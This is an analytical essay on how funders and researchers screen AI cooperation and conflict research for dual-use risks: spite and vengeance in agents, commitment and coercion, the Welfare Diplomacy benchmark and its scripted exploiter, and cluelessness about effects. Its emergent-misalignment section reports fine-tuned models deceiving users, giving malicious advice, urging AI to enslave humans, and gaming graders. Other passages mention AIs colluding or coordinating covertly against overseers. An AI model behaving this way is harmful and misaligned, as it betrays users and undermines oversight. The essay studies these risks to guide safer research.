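Suppose B's spite has a weight of 1 and A knows it. If A makes a final offer, it has to leave B about 40 units, because B would rather fight than accept less. If B's developer removes the spite and A finds out, A can offer 30. The change leaves B with 10 fewer units and fails CLR's check for exploitability.

If A doesn't find out that B is no longer spiteful, it will keep offering 40. If A never knew that B was spiteful, it would have demanded 70, and B would have fought and ended up with 30 on average. In that case, B would lose nothing if its spite were removed, and A would gain 20 units. Removing spite therefore makes an agent easier to exploit only if its rivals learn about the change and respond to it.

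Macé and colleagues expect rivals to know too little about an AI's preferences to respond much to a reduction in its spite, or to have already committed to a bargaining position. They also think reducing spite matters most in AIs that don't behave as their developers intended, and humans have less reason to mind if such an AI gets a worse deal. They judge that reducing spite is "moderately more likely to be net-positive than net-negative".

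How safe it is to remove spite depends on how it arose. If it arose in training because it intimidated rivals, they must have been able to see it then, and they may also notice when it is gone. If it arose from relative scoring or human data, rivals may never have noticed it, so removing it is safer.

The welfare test usually favours less spite. *Comparative statics of altruism and spite* shows that if everyone in a symmetric interaction becomes less spiteful, their total payoff can fall only if the outcome is unstable. Outsiders can lose even when the outcome is stable. In the example of two electricity companies, when both lose their spite, their combined earnings rise from 18.8 to 22.2, but they sell less at a higher price. If the total includes what customers gain by paying less than the electricity is worth to them, it falls from 46.9 to 44.4.

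### Telling spite from deterrence

An agent without spite may still retaliate to protect its future earnings. Spite is therefore easier to identify when there are no future earnings to protect. Suppose A overdraws on the last day of a contract, B expects no further dealings, and B can spend 2 units to make A lose 6. A selfish B would not retaliate, but a vengeful B would if it gave A's losses more than one third of the weight it gave its own.

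Vengefulness can deter cheating where self-interest can't, because an agent might not cheat if it expects the other side to retaliate even at a loss to itself. A developer who removes vengefulness from an AI may have to replace it with a commitment to retaliate. Macé and colleagues consider training AIs to follow the punishment policies they would have chosen in advance, but expect this to be difficult. It would also bring back the dual-use problem with commitment, since an AI that can commit to retaliating may also be able to commit to carrying out coercive threats.

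A committed agent and a vengeful one would both punish A on the last day, but probably with different severity. The committed agent needs only a penalty large enough to deter. A vengeful agent that puts a weight of 0.5 on A's losses would keep adding punishment as long as each unit of payoff it gave up reduced A's payoff by more than 2 units.

People often fail to distinguish vengeance from deterrence. A 2019 review of research on revenge, cited by Macé and colleagues, found that people choose punishments more to match the offence than to prevent future ones. People also take revenge in games even when they know they won't meet the other player again. An AI trained on human data may therefore learn vengeance along with deterrence.

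Researchers can look for spite by recording whom an agent punishes and when. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026), language models contributed to a shared fund and could then pay to fine one another. Some models fined high contributors more heavily than low ones. The models that did this most were already doing it in the first round, before anyone had fined them, so retaliation doesn't explain it. This doesn't prove they were spiteful, since they may have misunderstood the game. A model with 32 billion parameters tended to fine low contributors instead.

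### From measuring properties to studying personas

In 2024, CLR included spite in a wider research programme. Taylor's *Measurement Research Agenda* set out to find properties that would "robustly" make AI systems more likely to contribute to suffering on an astronomical scale. The candidates included spite, vengefulness, a taste for risk and a tendency to make large threats, as well as the lack of skills such as finding mutually beneficial deals or designing surrogate goals. CLR did not plan to test for dangerous capabilities itself in the near future, because it thought other groups were already doing so.

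Taylor also proposed studying whether training a model to resist exploitation makes it more punitive, and whether developers can improve cooperative skills faster than skills for escalating conflict. The answers would help a developer screen interventions. Maxime Riché, a CLR researcher, was already training models to act spitefully in simple games to see whether they became spiteful elsewhere, but the agenda contains no results.

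The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) now marks this agenda as superseded. In its *2025 Plans*, research on how models negotiate was one of three contenders for its main empirical programme, alongside AI personas and AI tools for strategy research. CLR intended to choose according to tractability, its team's skills and opportunities to collaborate, and it gave personas priority. The plans don't suggest that it rejected or advised against research on negotiation.

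The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Model Persona Research Agenda* (2026) shifts the focus from measuring harmful properties to understanding and steering how they emerge. It also covers motives for causing suffering outside conflict, so it gives more weight to spite, sadism and punitiveness. It defines a persona as a collection of traits that tend to occur together. Training that reinforces some of these traits may bring out the others, because the model learned from human text that they belong to the same kind of character.

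This could make spite easier to prevent, if a developer can encourage a persona that lacks it. It also makes it harder to change spite without changing other traits. CLR's *A case for model persona research* acknowledges that strong enough training might produce the same tendencies whatever persona a model starts with, and that future AIs might have personas unlike any human character.

### When narrow training changes broad traits

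The best evidence that a model's traits change together is emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. The models then gave malicious advice, deceived people and asserted that AI should enslave humans in conversations unrelated to code. A 2026 version of the work reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases.

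When the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the broad misalignment didn't appear. The flawed code alone therefore doesn't explain the misalignment, and the motive that the examples imply seems to matter more than the act of writing insecure code.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the comparison on four models, including GPT-4.1 and Qwen3.5, using both insecure code and matching secure code. Alignment, measured from 30 answers to each of eight open-ended questions, fell in all four models after training on insecure code. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the damage varied from question to question, and that a model's internal activity before the training could help predict where it would appear.

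Data that looks harmless can have similar effects. In another study on CLR's list, Taylor and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on examples of cheating the grader in small tasks such as writing poems. The model then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. Training GPT-4.1 only on unpopular tastes in art and music led to misaligned answers 15.9% of the time.

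*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an explanation that fits CLR's. A model first learns to simulate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them. A model that secretly sabotages a user's code acts like a malicious character, so training on such examples may select that character for other tasks too.

Researchers usually test for emergent misalignment with open-ended questions rather than bargaining games, so their results don't show how often competitive training would make a negotiator spiteful. The results do show that developers can't assume training on a narrow task will affect only behaviour on that task. This includes training against spite, since penalising every act of retaliation, for example, might teach a model to be submissive in general.

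### Suppressing one trait and keeping another

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, limited the spread of an unwanted trait by adding an instruction that asked for the trait during training, then removing the instruction afterwards. They think this works because the instruction already accounts for the trait, so training puts less pressure on the model to adopt it everywhere.

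Researchers first trained GPT-4.1 on answers to maths questions written in capitalised Spanish. When the training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish", the finished model answered new questions in English, often still in capitals. They then added "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to the training prompt for three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, including insecure code and unpopular tastes. Misalignment almost disappeared, though the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

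This suggests a way to reduce spite without making agents less competitive. A developer could keep using zero-sum games for the skills they teach, but tell the agent during training that its task is to harm its opponent. However, Tan and colleagues tested only training by imitation, and game-playing agents usually learn by trial and error. They cite another team's evidence that a similar technique can work in trial-and-error training, but that evidence is about models exploiting badly specified tasks, not spite.

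Inoculation can also have side effects. Inoculating GPT-4.1 against Spanish made it worse at learning to write in capitals, though a smaller Qwen model didn't have this problem. Models inoculated against misalignment could still show it when given prompts about writing code that didn't mention malice. A 2026 post on the Center on Long-Term Risk's list reports that wanted traits can also become tied to the training prompt and fade when it is removed. Rewording the prompt during training restored the wanted traits but also increased the unwanted ones.

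Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, reduced both problems with a small number of clean examples, which showed the wanted trait without the unwanted one. They tested six pairs of traits, such as giving historical context and giving dangerous advice about extreme sports. Clean examples made up 5% of the data, but the researchers repeated them to fill a quarter of the training. They gave these examples varied, ordinary prompts and inoculated the rest. On average, the models kept more of the wanted trait and showed much less of the unwanted one than under standard inoculation.

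The model still showed the unwanted trait when explicitly asked to. When the researchers replaced half of the inoculated examples with clean ones, such requests brought out roughly half as much of the trait. A user who wanted a spiteful negotiator might therefore still get one by asking.

If the method works for spite, the wanted trait would be proportionate retaliation, and the clean examples would show agents that deter cheats without excessive punishment. A developer might mislabel some examples. In these experiments, inoculating clean examples by mistake hardly mattered, but treating mixed examples as clean let through much more of the unwanted trait. A developer could therefore treat only the clearest examples of fair punishment as clean.

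## How the tests were used in grants, benchmarks and publication

Funders and researchers make screening decisions when they choose which projects to support, what to measure and what to publish. These decisions are more public than those of a developer, who can separate fair punishment from vengeance in private. Several funders and researchers have written about their concerns over dual-use skills, but they have seldom explained how those concerns affected a particular choice.

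### The Cooperative AI Foundation's criteria

In its mission statement, the Cooperative AI Foundation aims to support research that advances cooperative capabilities significantly relative to dual-use ones. Under this wording, a project that improved a dual-use skill could still qualify if it improved beneficial skills more. The foundation describes Clifton and Martin's March 2022 seminar as recent in the statement, so it probably adopted this aim around that time.

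The Cooperative AI Foundation later made this aim more specific in its 2025 call for research on capabilities relevant to cooperation. It said it was particularly likely to fund definitions and metrics that separate desirable uses of a capability from undesirable ones. It also wanted rigorous arguments about whether each capability is desirable, either in general or in important real-world cases, and invited research on how far the beneficial capabilities can be developed separately from harmful ones.

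With that last request, the foundation was paying applicants to find out whether its own criterion can work. If nobody can separate the good and bad uses of general persuasive skill, for example, any project that improves the skill will advance both. Funding measurement first is sensible because measuring an ability usually improves it less than building it does, although developers can train models to score well on a published measure.

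The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* (2025) sets out the general rules for applicants. Reviewers inside and outside the foundation read two-page pre-proposals, then invite a few applicants to submit full proposals. In these rules, the foundation stresses cost-effectiveness, relevance to future AI systems, and problems between agents with different objectives. Dual-use risk appears in the description of the capabilities area, not in the general rules.

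The foundation is unlikely to fund research with commercially valuable results, because other funders would pay for it. This general rule may screen out some dual-use work by accident. It probably excludes a project to build a better all-purpose negotiator, but it would not exclude a theoretical study of how to make threats credible, which few companies would pay for.

### What the foundation funded

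The Cooperative AI Foundation lists its grants up to December 2024 with short summaries, and another of its pages, from July 2025, adds several more. The table compares six projects related to skills or preferences discussed earlier.

| Project and lead researchers | Grant | Period | Harmful uses or traits mentioned in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling opponent shaping (Khan) | £10,000 | 2023 | None |
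| Negotiation in language models (Jaques and Levine) | $450,000 | 2023–2025 | Deception and coercion, as things to defend against |
| Commitment by a leader (Gerstgrasser and Parkes) | $140,000 | 2024 | None |
| Adapting to new teams (Vinitsky) | $150,974 | 2024–2025 | Exploitation by others |
| Other-regarding goals (Taylor, at CLR) | £74,344 | 2025–2026 | Spite |
| Coercive capabilities (Hatz) | SEK 639,830 | 2025–2026 | Coercion, as the main subject |

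The last two projects fit the written criteria best. Besides measuring coercive abilities, Hatz plans to model the risks at different levels of ability. Taylor's project is about whether a model that has seen more examples of behaviour consistent with a goal, such as spite, is more likely to acquire that goal in later reinforcement learning. It concerns what models tend to do, so it need not make them more skilled at anything.

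Jaques and Levine's benchmark was meant to cover negotiation, deception, moral reasoning and the modelling of other agents. Scoring all four could show whether a model that gets better at negotiating also gets better at deceiving. The project also aimed to develop better algorithms for cooperating in conversation, which carries more risk.

Khan's project is harder to classify because it tested existing shaping methods against new kinds of learner, which helps people understand the danger, but also extended them to more complex games, which makes them more powerful. The summary presents shaping as a way to guide opponents towards better outcomes, but in the experiments described earlier, shapers also learned to extort them. The grant was small, however, and £10,000 is the least the foundation would later consider.

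Gerstgrasser and Parkes studied how a leader can commit to a strategy that promotes cooperation among others. The leader may be the designer of the game or an agent in it. If the operator of the shared power plant commits to fining whoever overdraws, companies A and B can both gain. But if A is the leader and uses a similar algorithm to find the best commitment for itself, B may be worse off, like the follower in Sauerberg and Oesterheld's example. The project's stated aim would favour the first use, but the method might work for either.

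The four earlier projects began before the 2025 call, so only the mission statement applied to them. The one-paragraph summaries don't give reviewers' reasons, so the omission of extortion by opponent shapers isn't evidence that reviewers overlooked it. They may have discussed it and decided that the benefits were larger, or that the field needed to understand the problem. Without the reviewers' reasons, outsiders also can't tell whether the foundation has ever turned down a proposal because it was dual-use.

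### The 2026 joint call

In 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation joined Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency in a much larger funding call. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* announces grants of up to $1 million each from a fund of up to $10 million.

The full terms, in Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, exclude work aimed mainly at making AI agents more capable, "including their general cooperative capabilities", unless it has a clear safety motivation. They also exclude any project whose main product is a system that performs better at some task, with safety analysis as an afterthought, however the applicants describe it.

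This is the clearest exclusion in any of the foundation's funding documents, and it is stricter than the 2022 mission statement. The funders leave topics out because other programmes cover them, because they concern single agents, or because they fall outside the call's technical focus on whole systems. They do not cite the risk that the work might help agents coerce others, so the exclusion is not a finding that general cooperative skill is too dangerous. The safety exception also depends on the researchers' aims, so a well-intentioned project on opponent shaping could still qualify.

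The funders come closer to screening for coercion when they discuss commitment. They want methods for making commitments credible without an outside enforcer, and are especially interested in features that reduce downside risks. Their examples include commitments that depend on each other, limits on what a delegated agent may do, and cancellation that others can verify. They also want defences against threats and malicious delegates. A project that made commitments more reliable without any of these features would therefore be a weaker candidate, though the terms don't rule it out.

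Hammond and colleagues, whose survey helped inspire the call, list "commitment and trust" among seven sources of risk that can lead to miscoordination, conflict or collusion. In a passage on coercion reprinted by PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of AI risks, they want designers to prevent AI systems from using coercive tactics and from being susceptible to them. An intervention that only reduces susceptibility could produce agents that resist extortion but still practise it. The survey classifies failures and their sources, which helps readers spot such hazards, but it doesn't rank interventions for funders.

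The call also excludes methods for training individual agents to be more cooperative if the researchers evaluate the agents only alone or in pairs. A wider evaluation could reveal harms to outsiders that several of the proposed tests miss, such as customers' losses when A and B fix prices.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists eight considerations for choosing between eligible proposals, including scientific quality, cost and potential impact. Impact means improving scientific understanding or people's ability to evaluate and control risks from groups of agents. None of the eight involves subtracting the new risks a project might create. The foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) lists three similar criteria: impact, academic excellence and commitment to the field. One of the new fellows will study the internal circuits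 that let agents coordinate covertly, which should help people detect collusion but might also help someone hide it. Reviewers may have weighed this under "impact", but the announcement doesn't go into that much detail.

### Welfare Diplomacy

A funder that wants to separate good uses from bad ones needs a benchmark that measures both. *Welfare Diplomacy*, designed by Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues from several institutions including CLR and the Cooperative AI Foundation, was an early attempt to build one. In ordinary Diplomacy, seven powers compete for 34 supply centres, and the first to hold 18 wins. Players can gain only at others' expense, so a skilled player spends much of the game deceiving and betraying others.

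The variant instead ends after a fixed number of years, and nobody wins outright. Each player tries to maximise its own welfare points. A player with five centres and two units earns 3 points that year, and would earn 5 by disbanding both units. But a player without units can't defend its centres, so each player has to decide how far to trust its neighbours.

The designers set three requirements for a benchmark. Skilled play should depend more on abilities that promote cooperation among all the players than on betrayal or deals that harm outsiders, a requirement for which they cite Sandbrink and colleagues' idea of differential progress. The game should also let everyone gain by cooperating, and it should contain real disputes over how to divide the gains.

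To score cooperation, the researchers had seven copies of an agent play each other, multiplied together their average points per year, and took the seventh root. This kind of average is called root Nash welfare. In the best possible result, six players hold five centres and one holds four, with all units disbanded after the first year, which scores about 4.84 by this formula. If one player instead held 28 centres and the others held one each, the score would fall to about 1.6, even though the total number of centres would be the same.

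The researchers tested six language models in ten-year games. GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. The researchers say the models generally attained high welfare, but their detailed results are more mixed. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat a policy of random moves, but many of the agents did no better than random. Each condition had only five games, and developers have since replaced all these models.

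### How the exploitation test worked

The researchers next built an exploiter, which combined GPT-4 with a program that had learned to play ordinary Diplomacy by reinforcement learning:

1. It played peacefully, as GPT-4, until three years had passed or the other players had ten or fewer units between them.
2. It switched to the conquest program and seized centres from its disarmed neighbours.
3. Once it had captured more than ten centres, or two years remained, it switched back to GPT-4, disbanded its units and collected welfare points.

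A single exploiter could profit at the others' expense. The language models disarmed while a neighbour was plainly attacking, kept attributing peaceful motives to it long afterwards, and failed to organise a joint defence.

For one exploiter, the exploitability score is how many more points it earns than it would by playing normally. For two, it is the smaller of their gains. The researchers tried several choices of exploiter and reported the highest score. Suppose each player normally earns 4 points a year. A lone exploiter that earns 9 has a score of 5. Two exploiters that earn 8 and 6 gain 6 points between them, but their score is only 2. The researchers found lower scores with two exploiters even though the pair conquered more of the map, so a lower score doesn't always mean less harm. The score also leaves out what the victims lose.

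The researchers had first tried prompting language models to act as exploiters, but this worked much less well than adding the conquest program, so most of the skill at exploitation came from outside the models. The test measures how easily others could exploit a model, but provides little evidence of how well the model could exploit others or whether it would try.

Because of this gap, training can improve both of the benchmark's scores and still make an agent more predatory. The table gives an invented example in which an agent divides 100 units of electricity with three kinds of partner.

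| Partner | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the agent | 45 each | 50 each |
| An exploiter | Agent 25, exploiter 75 | Agent 40, exploiter 60 |
| A trusting partner | Agent 60, partner 40 | Agent 80, partner 20 |

After training, the copies do better and the exploiter's advantage over normal play falls from 30 units to 10. A benchmark with only these two measures would count the training as a clear success. The training also halved what a trusting partner receives, but only the last pairing measures this.

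### Does the game favour cooperative skill?

The researchers argued that Welfare Diplomacy encourages differential progress, citing as evidence that players captured centres from each other much less often than in the ordinary game. But the agents in the two games had different rules and goals, so the comparison mainly shows that the new game gives players less reason to attack. The researchers didn't train any models on Welfare Diplomacy, so these results can't show whether training would improve cooperation more than conquest.

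Their mathematical analysis gives some reason for doubt. They proved that on a simplified board with at least six players, everyone can agree to disarm early, and that all players are generally better off the earlier they do so. But early disarmament leaves time for someone to rearm and seize undefended centres, so the agreement holds only if the others can act together to take the cheat's centres in return. The researchers rightly count this as a cooperative ability. A coalition could also use it to demand centres from a peaceful neighbour, much as a punishment policy can be used for extortion if someone changes what triggers it.

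High scores on both measures would therefore probably require some coercive skill, at least against opponents that cheat. This skill is reasonable to want in an agent, but it means the benchmark rewards a dual-use ability along with purely beneficial ones. The researchers acknowledge that future work needs a way to tell cooperation from collusion, and that evaluators should pair agents with varied partners as well as with copies of themselves.

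Some later work tests cooperation and coercion together. Vinitsky's project uses Welfare Diplomacy to study whether agents can form high-welfare coalitions with unfamiliar partners and resist exploitative strategies. Piche and colleagues' Trust-and-Split experiments paired agents with both greedy partners and unconditional cooperators. Other recent evaluations cover only one of the two, as CoopEval did with cooperation and the simulated Greenland dispute did with coercion. Because these evaluations used different scenarios, comparing their results can't show whether progress on one came with progress on the other.

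### Contests that reward harming rivals

The way a benchmark ranks entrants can also encourage the wrong behaviour. The Cooperative AI Foundation has sponsored contests to improve cooperative skills, including one in 2023 that drew 672 submissions from 117 teams and tested bargaining, enforcement and commitment. Its *Cooperative AI Contest* (2024) defined cooperative intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare. An agent that succeeds by exploiting its partners shouldn't count as cooperative under this definition, but a contest can still reward it.

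In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Oesterheld explains how tournaments can reward entrants for harming each other. In a typical tournament, every strategy plays every other and the highest scorers win. Suppose an entrant is 3 points behind the leader and can give up 1 point to make the leader lose 5. An entrant that wanted only points would have no reason to do this, but one that wants to win would, because it would finish 1 point ahead. Macé and colleagues want developers to remove the same relative scoring from training.

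Oesterheld's remedy is to split the entrants into two groups. Each strategy plays only against the other group, and the organisers rank it only against others in its own group, so harming an opponent can't improve an entrant's rank. However, each strategy meets about half as many opponents, which makes the results less reliable. Outsiders could also restore the incentive to harm opponents by comparing scores across the groups and announcing an overall winner.

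He guesses that the problem is minor in simple Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments, where players have few ways to hurt each other at little loss to themselves, and more serious in complex games. It also grows when there are few entrants, or when two strong entrants can recognise each other. The remedy passes CLR's backfire checks fairly easily, since it removes a reason to harm opponents without requiring anyone to concede more.

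### What CLR chose to test

CLR's 2026 work on safe Pareto improvements (SPIs) includes the most explicit screening decisions by any of these organisations. DiGiovanni plans to test whether models make clear mistakes that could prevent them from using SPIs later. A model might recommend an irreversible commitment, misunderstand what an SPI is, reject one because of confused reasoning about the other side's incentives, or fail to look into the alternatives when it has time.

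He chose these narrow failures over broad patterns of bargaining behaviour partly because changing how a model bargains could have large and harmful side effects. Suppose a model has read the definition of an SPI but says that giving A 20 more units of electricity and B 5 fewer is an SPI because the total rises. The model is wrong, since B is worse off. Correcting this mistake should have little effect on how much the model demands. Training it to be generally less aggressive would affect its demands directly and could make it exploitable.

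Outside advice also influenced the choice. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Summer Update 2026* (2026), people from other organisations at a workshop that February stressed the importance of testing for "unambiguously bad behaviors". CLR included this feedback in the agenda it published in April, and has since posted a brief report on its first evaluations.

Deciding what counts as unambiguous still requires judgement. DiGiovanni (2026), in *Evals for “SPI-incompatible” behavior and reasoning*, offers his "rough sense" of the boundary. One planned test, which checks whether models endorse SPI-incompatible commitments even when a user asks for them, seems close to that boundary. If B's owner wants to commit to demanding 45 units and the model talks the owner out of it, A may be able to claim a larger share. The model would have avoided a hasty commitment but weakened its own side,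 which is the kind of side effect that the narrow focus should prevent.

DiGiovanni recognises that the focus doesn't remove the risk. He thinks it natural to share the results with safety teams at AI companies and design remedies with them, but he intends to think further about how those remedies might backfire. He hasn't yet settled which would be safe enough to recommend.

### What CLR keeps private

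CLR is also building a benchmark of how well AI systems can do research on SPIs. Its tasks include telling good objections from superficially plausible ones, repairing flawed theoretical claims, and proving results. DiGiovanni says he takes seriously the danger of improving general conceptual reasoning, which could serve many other purposes. By default, CLR will therefore use the benchmark internally and not offer it to AI companies as a training target.

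Keeping the benchmark private probably has modest benefits and drawbacks. AI companies already train their models heavily on reasoning, so one specialised benchmark would add little to their general abilities. Privacy does make CLR's judgements harder to check. Another reason for it is that some tasks ask a model to reproduce results CLR hasn't published, and publication would reveal the answers.

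Welfare Diplomacy, by contrast, released its code in 2023 in the hope that the benchmark would inspire rapid improvements in cooperative capabilities, as earlier benchmarks had done for other skills. The paper warned that models might overfit to the test, and that it remained unclear how to build cooperative abilities without enabling collusion against human overseers. But a model trained to excel at the game would also get practice at negotiation, strategic planning and joint punishment. CLR's reason for keeping the SPI benchmark private applies at least as strongly to these skills.

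The two choices may not reflect a single policy. Clifton, then at CLR, co-supervised the earlier project, but most of its authors worked elsewhere, and language models were much weaker in 2023. Releasing a benchmark also lets others find its flaws and measure how easily people could exploit new models. A consistent policy would have to weigh these benefits in both cases against the risk that someone trains a model on the benchmark.

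### Matching decisions to reasons

Only a few of these decisions have a published reason that outsiders can compare with a written test. Welfare Diplomacy links its rules directly to differential progress. DiGiovanni links the narrow evaluations to possible side effects, and the private benchmark to dual-use reasoning. Macé and colleagues set out how reducing spite could do harm before judging that it was more likely to help.

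Some other decisions were made for different reasons and don't imply that the work would help agents coerce others. CLR put personas ahead of negotiation for practical reasons. It says limited capacity is holding back its SPI work, so a project may be missing from its plans only because nobody has time for it. The joint call excluded general cooperative capabilities because they were outside the programme's scope.

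Some of the most important judgements are based partly on unpublished work. These include DiGiovanni's suggestion that the case for SPIs may hold under weaker assumptions, and Clifton's warning about partial improvements in credibility, which comes closest to advice against a whole class of interventions.

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has also begun to study how to screen its own work. It planned research for 2025 on when and how interventions robustly reduce the risk of vast suffering. Its annual review (CLR, 2025) describes this research as providing tools for judging whether its work on personas and SPIs could make things worse.

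The foundation could add a sentence to each grant summary naming the most likely harmful use of the research and explaining why reviewers accepted the risk. It could also report how many proposals it turned down mainly because they were dual-use, without identifying the applicants. Outsiders could then see whether reviewers held a project on opponent shaping and one on commitment to the same standard.

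## Whether an intervention's effects can be predicted well enough

Holding every project to the same standard helps only if reviewers can tell roughly what each project will do. They may not be able to, because companies might build the same capability without the research, the results may depend on who gets the capability first, and consequences decades away could outweigh everything a reviewer can foresee. Screening can still be useful, but these doubts limit what reviewers can conclude from it.

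### If companies will build it anyway

Suppose companies will give their agents much better persuasive skills in five years, and conflict researchers could bring this forward to four. In each year of use, these skills would prevent fights that would have destroyed 8 units of value, but enable deception that destroys 11. The research adds one year of use, so it does 3 units of net harm. If no company had been working on the skills, the research would have done that much harm every year. Research that only speeds up a capability therefore has a smaller effect, good or bad, than research that creates it, but a harmful effect is still harmful.

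Researchers might reply that the extra year gives them time to develop defences. If those defences saved 1 unit a year for five years, the project would have a net benefit of 2 units. But researchers can often work on defences by testing models that companies have already released.

Side effects don't shrink in this way, because they come from the intervention and not from the capability. Suppose some training would guarantee that AIs use safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), a benefit of 100 units, but would also make the AIs too submissive, a harm of 15 units. If the AIs had only a 20% chance of using SPIs without the training, the expected benefit of the training is 80 units, which easily outweighs the side effect. If they had a 90% chance, the expected benefit is only 10 units, and the training does more harm than good.

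This matters for CLR's work, since DiGiovanni expects AIs to use SPIs by default. He still thinks the stakes justify trying to make this more likely, because general progress in AI may not lead AIs to reason carefully about unfamiliar ways of bargaining. He puts less emphasis on the danger that AIs might adopt SPIs only after the first serious conflicts have broken out, because asking companies not to rule SPIs out is less controversial than asking them to speed up their adoption.

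In a 2022 series, Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni asked more generally when technical work on conflict makes a difference. According to summaries by the Center on Long-Term Risk, they considered whether capable AIs might fail to avoid conflicts that are bad even by the AIs' own standards, and whether conflicts that people would find terrible might not be bad by those standards. They also examined when AIs that try to do what their developers intend could still end up in conflicts the developers wouldn't endorse. If none of these things could happen, ordinary progress in AI capabilities and alignment would prevent the conflicts, and specialised research would add little.

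A reviewer should therefore compare a project with what companies would do without it, and count all of its side effects. Companies have good reason to pay for agents that win negotiations, but less reason to pay for tests of how a trusting partner fares against those agents. Research on such tests therefore probably changes more than research on the agents.

### Who gets the ability, and when

The controllers in the electricity dispute show how much timing matters. A's controller enforces a threat, and B's controller refuses to give in to one. The table shows each side's gains and losses.

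| Who binds itself | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B first, and A can see it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A first, and B can see it | +15 | −15 | 0 |
| Both, before either sees the other's commitment | −5 | −20 | −25 |

The technology is the same in every row but its effects differ, so no single verdict on it can be right. This problem is not limited to commitment. For example, shaping agents cooperated with their equals and extorted naive learners. Gains in coercive skill may largely cancel out, but only if both sides receive them at about the same time. A moderately credible commitment device may also cause more conflict than one that is barely or perfectly credible.

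Timing also matters for SPIs, partly because surrogate goals may have to come before other bargaining commitments. DiGiovanni also points out that if agents find it harder to agree on an SPI once one side has committed, a cautious developer could lose the option by waiting. Even as AIs improve, they may not correct mistaken views on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, so the attitudes of early AIs and their developers could influence whether later AIs use SPIs.

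One answer is to attach conditions to the verdict on a commitment device, as medicines regulators do when they approve a drug for particular patients at particular doses. For example, a developer might offer refusal devices to likely targets first, or release a device only when everyone it affects can inspect it. But it is hard to know whether the conditions hold, and whether they will still hold after rivals respond.

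### CLR's work on when to intervene

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) calls its research on screening its own interventions "strategic readiness". For 2025, its researchers planned to consider how AI might develop in the near term, prepare for different scenarios, and model the effects of interventions to find the conditions under which CLR should push for them.

By the end of that year, the Center on Long-Term Risk said it better understood when attempts to promote SPIs might undermine them. For 2026, it planned to analyse how its work on personas and SPIs could backfire, and to monitor real-world developments that would signal it was time to act. It hoped to hire one researcher to continue this work.

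The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) has kept much of its strategic readiness research private. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether it has ever led CLR to delay or abandon an intervention, and developers elsewhere can't use the unpublished tools. CLR's website now lists two research agendas, on personas and safe Pareto improvements. It doesn't list strategic readiness, but CLR may still be working on it, since that work mainly supported the other two agendas.

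CLR did publish one short piece of this thinking in November 2025. DiGiovanni, in *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, calls an intervention robust to the extent that the case for it doesn't depend on factors that are unusually hard to estimate, such as ways of backfiring that nobody has discovered yet. He credits Leskelä with the framework, which separates two questions:

- **Outcome robustness:** Would changing the target in the intended direction do more good than harm?
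- **Implementation robustness:** Would the intervention really change the target in that direction, without changing anything else enough to outweigh the benefit?

CLR's candidate interventions have different weaknesses. A developer might succeed in making commitments somewhat more credible and still cause more conflict, which is a failure of outcome robustness. Reducing spite seems a better target, but penalising every act of retaliation might make a model submissive, which is a failure of implementation robustness. DiGiovanni warns that people can easily check one kind of robustness and neglect the other. They may also stop checking once they know that an intervention changes what it targets, and overlook its other effects.

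His own examples are on a much larger scale. Work on AI safety might make AI companies complacent, or increase the risk of a great-power war fought with new weapons. He even considers it unclear whether humans colonising space would be better than misaligned AIs doing so. If reviewers had to settle questions like this, they could hardly describe any change to how AIs bargain as robust.

### When nobody knows whether the effect is good

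An invented example shows how this kind of uncertainty can defeat a calculation. Counting all its effects, including those in the distant future, an intervention reduces losses by 10 units with probability *p* and otherwise increases them by 12. Its expected value is

10*p* − 12(1 − *p*) = 22*p* − 12

which is positive if *p* is above about 0.55. If all anyone can honestly say is that *p* lies between 0.4 and 0.7, the expected value lies between −3.2 and +3.4.

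If people follow the usual advice and act on their best estimate, a difference of 0.01 can change their decision. An estimate of 0.55 gives an expected value of +0.1, and 0.54 gives −0.12. *Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) argues that such precision is often arbitrary, especially when people know there are relevant possibilities they haven't thought of.

They instead represent a person's beliefs with a set of probability distributions, known as imprecise probabilities. One option is better than another only if its expected value is at least as high under every distribution in the set and higher under at least one. By this standard, intervening is neither better nor worse than doing nothing, and either choice is permissible. Philosophers call this cluelessness. It differs from thinking the two options equally good, because then a guaranteed bonus of 1 unit for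 intervening would make it the better option. Here the bonus would only move the range to between −2.2 and +4.4, so neither option would be better.

Work on AI conflict looks vulnerable to this argument. AIs that rarely fight each other might find it easier to collude against the people overseeing them, and a peaceful settlement could make an unfair division of power permanent. Kollin and colleagues cite similar warnings from the philosopher Simon Friederich, including that cutting nuclear arsenals could weaken deterrence and that drawing attention to catastrophic risks could give ideas to people who want to cause harm. A paper on how AIs might extort each other could also give such people ideas.

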